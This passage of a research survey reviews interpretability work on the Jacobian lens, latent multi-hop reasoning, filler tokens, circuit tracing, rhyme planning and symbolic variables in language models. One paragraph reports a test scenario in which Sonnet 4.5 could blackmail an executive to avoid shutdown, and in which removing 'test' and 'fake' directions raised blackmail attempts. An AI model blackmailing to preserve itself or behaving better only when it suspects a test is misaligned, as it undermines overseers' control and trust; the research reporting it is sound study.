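| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

A small share of the probe's variance therefore accounts for most of the probe's effect on the answer. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works largely by changing the lens part in later layers. However, holding the lens part fixed also keeps the original country in place throughout the workspace layers. The figure may be as low as 6% partly because the remainder cannot outweigh this contradictory signal, even if it has some influence of its own.

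A similar experiment on the model's reports found an even larger difference. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category and then name it, and they swapped the item's representation for another item's at every token position. Swapping only the lens part, which holds 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, although the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

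Training a model to match whole hidden states with a plain squared-error loss would give little weight to the part of the state that had the largest effect in these results. This is because the loss weights each part by its variance.

### Removing the active lens vectors

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each token, over a range of layers. They exempted the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the word the model was about to write.

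Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest ablation, which covered the widest range of layers. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The results on other tasks varied widely:

| Almost unaffected | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Completing analogies |
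| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Summarising and writing sonnets |

The researchers see this as a division between tasks that need only recognition or recall and tasks that need internal reasoning, but the form of the answer may explain some of it. Tasks in the left column require the model to choose, label or copy, while those in the right column require it to produce its own words. Performance on trivia questions fell sharply, even though they require little reasoning. Leaving the most likely next tokens untouched also does not protect words the model is planning to use later.

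School maths problems provide a better comparison, because the questions stay the same and only the use of written steps differs. The ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. One would expect this if the model normally holds intermediate results in the J-space and can write them down instead.

### Does the method guarantee its own results?

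The lens vectors come from gradients of the output, so changing them should affect the output whether or not the model reasons with them. This is a fair objection to the simplest experiments, such as swapping in the vector for "rugby" when a model is about to say "soccer" and finding that it says "rugby" instead.

The objection that a vector simply pushes the model towards a word is weaker for the spider experiment, where the "ant" vector promotes the word "ant" on average but the model answered "6". In another experiment, researchers described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asked the model to name a country that the sentence was not describing. Removing the "France" vector from late layers made the model less likely to say France. Removing it from the earlier part of the workspace had the opposite effect from removing a simple push towards the word. The model wrongly said France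 about five times as often, although it could still name France when asked for the country described. The early representation seems to help the model avoid the word. Removing the vector for a different country had a much smaller effect.

Nanda finds the evidence for stored intermediate variables compelling and considers a subtler alternative unlikely for Claude. In that alternative, the model represents Paris as a general "Frenchness" plus a direction for capital cities. It could then find the Frenchness and the need for a capital separately and add them, without working out "France" as a step. Swapping France for China would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness. Under this alternative, swapping Paris for Beijing should work about as well in the same layers. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate concept worked clearly better than swapping the answer in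 the layers before the answer appeared.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions where a small change grows strongly and consistently. This preference explains several of the earlier results without assuming that the model has a workspace. If a concept's effects vary greatly between contexts, they may partly cancel in the average, and the lens could miss a concept that the model uses.

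Interventions on longer answers are harder to interpret. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario". The share of runs where the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that suspicion of a test helped restrain the model. Nanda points out that removing the vectors may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. The two-step questions avoid this problem because the answer is the next token.

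### Concepts without a single token

The lens can only identify concepts that have their own token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". It also outputs only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together with no indication of how they are related.

Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial solution for longer words, the template lens. They asked Claude to write passages that stop just before a chosen word $w$, did this for about 12,700 common words, and averaged the hidden states at the end of the passages for each word. The word's direction is

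$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for that word, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This is the direction that best separates contexts where $w$ comes next from the others.

When asked for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the model answered "Russian". Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the first fragments of the names could not. In a larger test, the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words. But the template lens relies on correlations, like the tuned lens, and sometimes shows the final answer too early. It also needs a fixed list of words to start from.

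### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to a neuroscientific theory in which many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that they can all use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) welcome the comparison with the human global workspace. Two of them, who helped develop the theory, examine it in detail. They see strong parallels in how the contents can be reported and used for many purposes. But the human workspace depends on loops of activity between brain areas, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. The model has about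 25 active lens vectors, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though this count overstates its capacity because many of the vectors represent aspects of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the workspace, and one or two in any single layer.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. They fed the model blends of two countries' embeddings. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through the model represented one country or the other.

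Nanda does not judge the analogy and calls it the least interesting of the paper's claims. The spider and arithmetic experiments support the case for intermediate results whether or not the analogy holds.

### Open models and newer lenses

Several groups have since tried to improve the lens, especially in early layers, where its output is noisy. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that computing the derivatives differently gives clearer readings there. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, R-lens treats factors such as the rescaling in each layer as fixed when it computes these derivatives. This does not change the model's outputs.

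In October's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) combined this with a different way of averaging. Their J++ lens sorts hidden states into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one, mostly discarding the noisiest. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

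One replication attempt failed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on the two smallest GPT-2 models. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token in every layer of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. This is weak evidence about whether the Jacobian lens can recover intermediate steps, because Gurnee and colleagues also found it to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on words up to five tokens ahead, which it should handle well. GPT-2 may be a poor test, since the logit lens works unusually well on it and the models are very small.

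In *J-space, open models*, Elie let an AI agent run a series of experiments almost on its own, and warns that the design may not satisfy an expert. The division into early, middle and late layers reappeared in a small Qwen model. The effect of a small change to a middle layer kept fading over about 1,500 tokens without leveling off. The effects of changes to early layers faded more slowly. If these preliminary results hold up, the middle layers do not retain a concept for especially long, although the comparison with working memory might suggest that they do.

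The most informative replication so far is Nanda's, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the lens from only 25 prompts. It showed the expected intermediates in multilingual prompts and in prompts with misspelt words, and swapping these intermediates in the multilingual prompts changed the output. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to a mistake or to the weaker model. The group also noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model miss puns and rhymes more often, but Nanda calls this finding preliminary and has not ruled out that the steering disrupted the model in general.

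On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself consistently worked better, as the "Frenchness" explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions simple enough for Qwen relied too heavily on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The swaps therefore do not show that Qwen reaches the answer through the intermediate.

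## Answering two-step questions without writing the steps

Researchers have also looked for unwritten intermediate steps by making models answer two-step questions immediately. One example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The answer is Lula, and the bridge entity, which links the two steps, is Stevie Wonder. The model cannot write "Stevie Wonder" before answering, so if it identifies the singer, it does so in its hidden states.

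The example comes from Yang and colleagues, whose 2024 results are more mixed than the citation by Tack and colleagues suggests.

### Measuring each hop

Yang and colleagues built 45,595 prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ran them through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They looked for signs of each hop rather than scoring the answers. In a prompt about the mother of a song's singer, the first hop is from the song to the singer and the second is from the singer to the mother.

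For the hop from song to singer, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their recall score is the log probability of the first token of the singer's name:

$$\text{recall}_\ell = \log\,\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)_{\text{Stevie}} .$$

They then changed the description so that it no longer meant Stevie Wonder, replacing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If recall had nothing to do with the description, the original would score higher half the time. In the best layer, the original scored higher than the version with a different song 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. With a different relation, the figures were 63% and 76%. The relation test is more informative because both versions contain the title "Superstition", which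 might by itself raise the score for "Stevie".

For the hop from singer to mother, they compared the model's next-token probabilities for the two-step prompt, $p_2$, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$:

$$\text{consistency} = -\tfrac12 H(p_2,p_1) - \tfrac12 H(p_1,p_2),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts the other. They calculated whether a tiny change to $h_\ell$ that raises recall of Stevie Wonder also raises consistency. In the best layer it did so for 64% of prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest.

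The effects are smaller than these percentages suggest, because a random change would also succeed half the time. If recall and answer were linked in just 28% of prompts and the rest came out at random, the score would be 64%.

For the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones.

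According to the abstract, models use the full pathway in more than 80% of prompts for certain types of question. Some results reach that level; for example, the middle-sized model passed both tests on 82% of prompts about the national anthem of a capital's country. But the paper uses a lower cut-off, 64%, to count up to 23% of question types as showing strong evidence. That cut-off is 80% for one hop multiplied by 80% for the other.

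This supports a modest version of the claim by Tack and colleagues. Llama-2 often recovers the bridge entity, and sometimes that influences the answer. The tests looked at one layer and one token position at a time, so they may have missed other routes. Still, larger models were better only at recovering the bridge entity, not at using it. Because latent reasoning was weak, Yang and colleagues suggest that strengthening it may need different training data, loss functions or architectures.

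### Removing the shortcuts

A biography of Stevie Wonder may mention both "Superstition" and Lula, and a model trained on it could learn to connect them without identifying the singer. It could also guess a common answer. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could easily guess. On the remaining questions, the best models of 2024 composed the two facts only about 8% of the time. The rate was over 80% when the bridge entity was a country but about 6% when it was a year, as in a question asking which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born.

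If a question relies on invented facts, a model can't have seen the answer in earlier text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. These successes are good evidence of latent reasoning, but the failures are harder to interpret because fine-tuning may store facts in a way that makes them harder to combine.

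Researchers can avoid this problem by putting all the facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026), models read three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then must give a birth year that was not stated directly. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably do better. Every model scored at least 99% on a simpler one-hop version. Changing the wording or the kind of two-hop question did not help. The researchers conclude that latent two-hop reasoning emerges late in training, which fits the premise that next-token prediction needs a lot of text to produce it.

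### Models from 2025 and 2026

The leading models of 2025 did much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them without a chain of thought (CoT) on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Each question template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. In some runs, Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem.

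| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step and 3.9% of three-step questions right. No model was clearly better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini scores are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

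In many of these questions, the answer to the first step is a number, so they resemble the questions about years more than the ones about countries. Gemini's 60% therefore suggests progress on the harder kind, although the two sets of questions are not directly comparable. Scores also depend heavily on which facts the questions use. Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31% on questions about better-known facts.

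In 2023, Leo Gao hypothesised that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. One of Gao's test questions asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. Sequential steps therefore seem to be much harder for these models than parallel ones.

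These questions are hard partly because the model has to recall the facts from memory. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts needed for each step. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of four-step questions. So the failure of the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* does not reflect a general limit of next-token prediction.

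*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models solve about 20% of grade-school maths problems before writing any reasoning, in languages including French and Chinese. The models showed little sign of this on harder competition problems. The paper concludes that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That seems too strong, since the models still needed written steps for about 80% of even the easier problems. Some of the immediate answers may also come from memory. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Opus 4.5 on well-known competition problems. The model immediately answered 80% to 90% of them correctly and did no worse on the harder ones, which suggests that the problems were in its training data.

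### Filler tokens and repeated questions

It is odd that counting to 300 should help a model name a chemical element, and earlier models got no such benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common question-answering and maths tests. Greenblatt tested newer models on arithmetic expressions with six to eight numbers, either repeating the problem ten times or adding a count to 100:

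| Model | Problem once | Ten repeats | Filler to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

Gemini's score may have fallen with filler because of the workaround. On less familiar competition problems, both methods raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. It still scored 50.4% without the sentence that explained the filler, which suggests that the gain didn't come from treating the filler as a hint to try harder.

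Repeating the question may help because the model can't attend to later words, so the hidden states at "mother" can reflect the song only when the question appears a second time. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so it cannot lengthen the longest possible chain of steps.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do at the filler positions. Filler had not clearly helped DeepSeek V3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic, but in this study 25 to several hundred dots or numbers helped it on several tasks. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 70% on two-step questions, such as the last letter of a state capital's name, and from 31% to 61% on short chains of equations. Filler placed before the question did not help.

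The logit lens showed intermediate results at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one number was readable early in the filler, the other later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. In the examples it got wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not. Like Llama-2, the model was worse at using intermediate results than at finding them. For the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as without filler, but were spread over more positions.

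To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues paired questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" that added the same number to different facts. They copied what attention reads at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run's ranking of next tokens, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place, and it became the top answer in 13% of pairs. Random damage would not usually raise one particular answer that far. For the equations, copying changed the answer in 35% of pairs but produced the other question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes came from spoiling the calculation. The bridge-entity swaps in Claude models succeeded much more often.

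In a further experiment on the sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the rise in rank, while copying the other 41 had little effect. The rise therefore very probably comes from the readable values.

### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 hand-written prompts. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. One question starts from a capital city and asks which inventor gave its airport its name, then how many letters are in the surname, then which element has that atomic number. Subramani made it longer by describing the capital less directly:

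| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The furthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as expected if Astra works through the extra steps. The answer never changes, so an association between Belgrade's airport and the element could explain a high score in the first row but not the decline. Subramani invented many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But the study is informal, and the published examples are the ones Subramani found most instructive. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

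The jump may have as much to do with architecture as with training. In an ordinary transformer, the model has to identify Stevie Wonder before it reaches the layers that could supply his mother's name. Brauer and colleagues describe 2024 work that found the bridge entity in early layers and the second hop in later ones. Copying a hidden state from a late layer back into an earlier one and continuing from there corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that the model got many of those answers wrong because it found the bridge entity too late.

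A looped transformer runs hidden states through the same layers more than once, so it has several chances to look up each fact. Subramani thinks Astra benefits from this design, but says OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model being more intelligent. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, still refers to "architecture rumors". If Astra does use looping, its results are weaker evidence about what next-token prediction produces in a standard transformer.

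### When the answer appears before the middle step

The explanation so far assumes that a model resolves the steps in order, each in a later layer than the one before. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with up to four steps. If the assumption holds for "The country where the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' was born is", Stevie Wonder should become readable first, then Lula, then the United States.

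They used a method called Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a second prompt designed to make the model describe whatever the state contains. If the description mentions Stevie Wonder, they count him as readable at that layer. They did this at the last token of the subject, which is "Superstition" here, and at the last token of the whole question. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, along with every single-step question involved. For Llama 3 8B, these were the average earliest layers:

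| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In four-step questions, the final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. They found no inversion in two-step questions, which most earlier studies had used. Inversion was also less clear in GPT-J, the older of the two models they tested. In GPT-J, the final answer became readable later than the first bridge entity at every question length, and only slightly before the second bridge entity in three-step questions.

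Their explanation is that early layers recall many related facts at once, and attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. At the end of the example question, the words "country" and "born" already make the United States a likely answer, whoever the singer is, so the answer could be readable early even if the model hasn't derived it. A model that knows every individual fact may still use a shortcut, so some of the early answers may come from the associations that the 2024 follow-up tried to exclude.

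Liu and colleagues also tested how much the early signal matters. They ran each question with noise added to the subject, then copied single damaged activations from that run into a normal one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, damage in the early layers had a larger effect at the end of the question than at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, early-layer damage had a much smaller effect at the end than at the subject. So Llama, which has the clearer inversion, seems to depend less on the early answer.

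The inversion therefore does not show that models skip the intermediate steps. But because of it, the order in which entities become readable is poor evidence of the order in which a model computes them, especially in longer questions. A model may follow a chain of hops and use an association at the same time, and the balance between them probably varies with the model and the question.

In the same data, models often failed to combine facts they could recall individually. When Llama 3 8B got every single-step fact right, it answered 59% of two-step questions and 41% of four-step questions correctly. For GPT-J, the figures were 44% and 19%. When the models failed, later entities were harder to read in the early layers, and even in the late layers the correct answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities.

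## Tracing plans and abstract variables through the network

In a two-step question, a lens can show when "Stevie Wonder" becomes readable, and a swap can show that the answer depends on it. Unlike either method, circuit tracing tries to identify the parts of the network that worked out the name and the parts that use it afterwards. It produces a diagram for one prompt, connecting each intermediate result to the components that computed it and those that use it.

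### How circuit tracing works

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes what an MLP receives and predicts what it will add to the residual stream. The simplest version computes

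$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(h) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ is an activation function and training keeps almost all the numbers in $z$ at zero. Each number belongs to one feature. Feature $i$ has an input vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and an output vector $d_i$, which it adds to the stream. Anthropic's more elaborate transcoder has 30 million features.

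The researchers then put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They kept the attention patterns from the original run and added an error term wherever the replacement departed from the real model. With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is easy to calculate. For two features at the same position, leaving out the rescaling, it is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

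Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the input vector of a "say Austin" feature. "Texas" then contributes 3 to the input of "say Austin". If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2 and nothing else contributes, "Texas" accounts for 60% of the input. Repeating this calculation for all the active features gives a graph of their connections. The researchers delete the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.

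For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles the swap of "spider" for "ant", but the graph also predicts what else should change. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" largely unaffected, while suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse.

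### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

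The plan also affected the words in between. The graph for "like" led back to the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the wording to lead up to "habit". The later swap of "fight" for "light" also changed the word before the rhyme. Steering towards "green" changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line about moonlight, which originally ended in "night", became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

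The 70% measures how well Haiku can write towards a word that someone else supplies. How often it plans without help is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had made no plan or the transcoder had missed it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Reading the future word with a probe is not enough, because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the hidden state changes the rhyme.

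Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task requires planning one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its circuits contained features for "accountant", and deleting such features made "an" less likely. When models wrongly chose "a", multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

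Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could also compute that one dog was left but still write "there are 1 dog". Like Llama-2 on two-step questions, they were better at finding an intermediate result than at using it.

Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. There was little sign of backward planning, because the steered model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the words it had written under steering. The circuits suggest that this is because the model writes most of the second line with little planning, then attends back to the first line near the end to retrieve the sound.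 A few features in the larger models did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning for rhymes even in the smallest models it tested. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, while steering at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Both studies find that planning gets stronger with model size. Haiku's ability to arrange a whole line around its last word may therefore be unusual among models of its generation, or it may require a larger model than most open studies can trace.

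Hanna and Ameisen offer an explanation relevant to the fourth premise, that next-token prediction leaves intermediate results weaker than they could be. In ordinary training, the model always continues from the real text. If it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" before predicting the next word, so "accountant" becomes easy to predict. The model is penalized for the one wrong prediction but not for how that mistake would have affected the rest of the sentence. They suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own words, would put more pressure on it to plan. If they are right, other training methods could improve on next-token prediction, and training on hidden states is only one of them.

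### Heads that work with variables

Following a rule such as "the third item repeats the first" requires a placeholder that can stand for any word, which is more abstract than the particular word involved in planning a rhyme. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such placeholders in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model patterns of random tokens. Written with ordinary words instead, a prompt might be "cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, fog ring", which should continue with "fog". The model was right 95% of the time after two examples, and because the tokens were random, it could not have relied on associations between them.

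They propose that three kinds of attention head do this in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn words into variables. At the second "cup", they attend to the first "cup" and copy its place in the example, with little information about the word itself. This marks the third item as an A, meaning a repeat of the first.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third item of each complete example, which is an A both times, and predict another A.
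3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, turn the variable back into a word. They attend to the A of the unfinished example and copy "fog".

To separate variables from words, Yang, Campbell and colleagues used pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. Here is a shortened version:

| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| cup tree cup, fog ring | the third item repeats the first | fog |
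| tree cup cup, ring fog | the third item repeats the second | fog |

They copied the output of attention heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head's output contains the word, the answer should still be "fog". If it contains the variable, the model should repeat the second item of "fog ring" and answer "ring", which is wrong for both prompts. Certain early and middle heads pushed the model towards "ring". With another pair of prompts, which shared a rule but had different answers, the late heads carried over the word. Random damage to the network would not produce such specific effects.

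They also removed heads in order, starting with the highest scorers in the copying tests. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three kinds. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same drop. The model therefore needs these heads for the task, although they may also have other functions. A classifier trained on the outputs of the early or middle heads could tell the two rules apart with over 98% accuracy on tokens it had never seen.

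The same three kinds of head appeared in all nine of the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models tested, but the evidence was unclear in the four GPT-2 models, which did poorly at the task. The three stages also appeared in letter-sequence puzzles and verbal analogies. In the analogies, though, heads that mattered for one relation often did not matter for another, so the model seems to reuse the strategy more than the specific heads. The symbolic induction heads are also largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which change with the format of a question. The variables may therefore still depend on a prompt's format even if they are independent of its words.

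In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used probes to find a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. A probe that learned rules from sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" transferred best to "oil pig pig oil" in the middle layers, where the words were harder to decode.

What makes a network develop variables? Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch to complete these patterns. They averaged the hidden states for each rule at the third item, added the difference between the two averages to a new prompt, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. The more varied the training data, the more often it switched:

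| What they varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

Architecture mattered much less, and even a network with no attention reached 100%. With small vocabularies, models first solved the task another way and developed variables only after much more training. The transformers formed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds, so they reproduced only part of Llama's mechanism.

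These models were trained only to predict a token, so models can learn abstract variables without a training target made of hidden states, at least on a task this simple. But token prediction did not reliably produce these variables while a shortcut still worked. In this experiment, more varied data was enough to fix that.

### Roles and fillers

A sentence needs more structure than an ABA pattern. If a hidden state were just the sum of a direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same state. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test a solution that coauthor Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. His solution describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each with a role, such as "subject" or "first in the list".

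Take the list "cat, dog", with (1, 2) as the vector for "cat" and (3, 1) for "dog". Let the role "first" be (1, 0) and "second" be (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is a table in which every number of one multiplies every number of the other. Adding the tables for the two items gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\!\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\!\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

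The list "dog, cat" gives a table with the columns exchanged, whereas simply adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for both lists. Multiplying the table by the role vector for "first" recovers (1, 2), which is "cat". For a real model, the researchers allow a further linear map:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors and $E$ is the predicted hidden state. The map can mix the numbers so thoroughly that none of them belongs to a single item. A model could instead have a separate direction for every pair, such as "cat in first place", but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that natural language would require a hopelessly large number of them.

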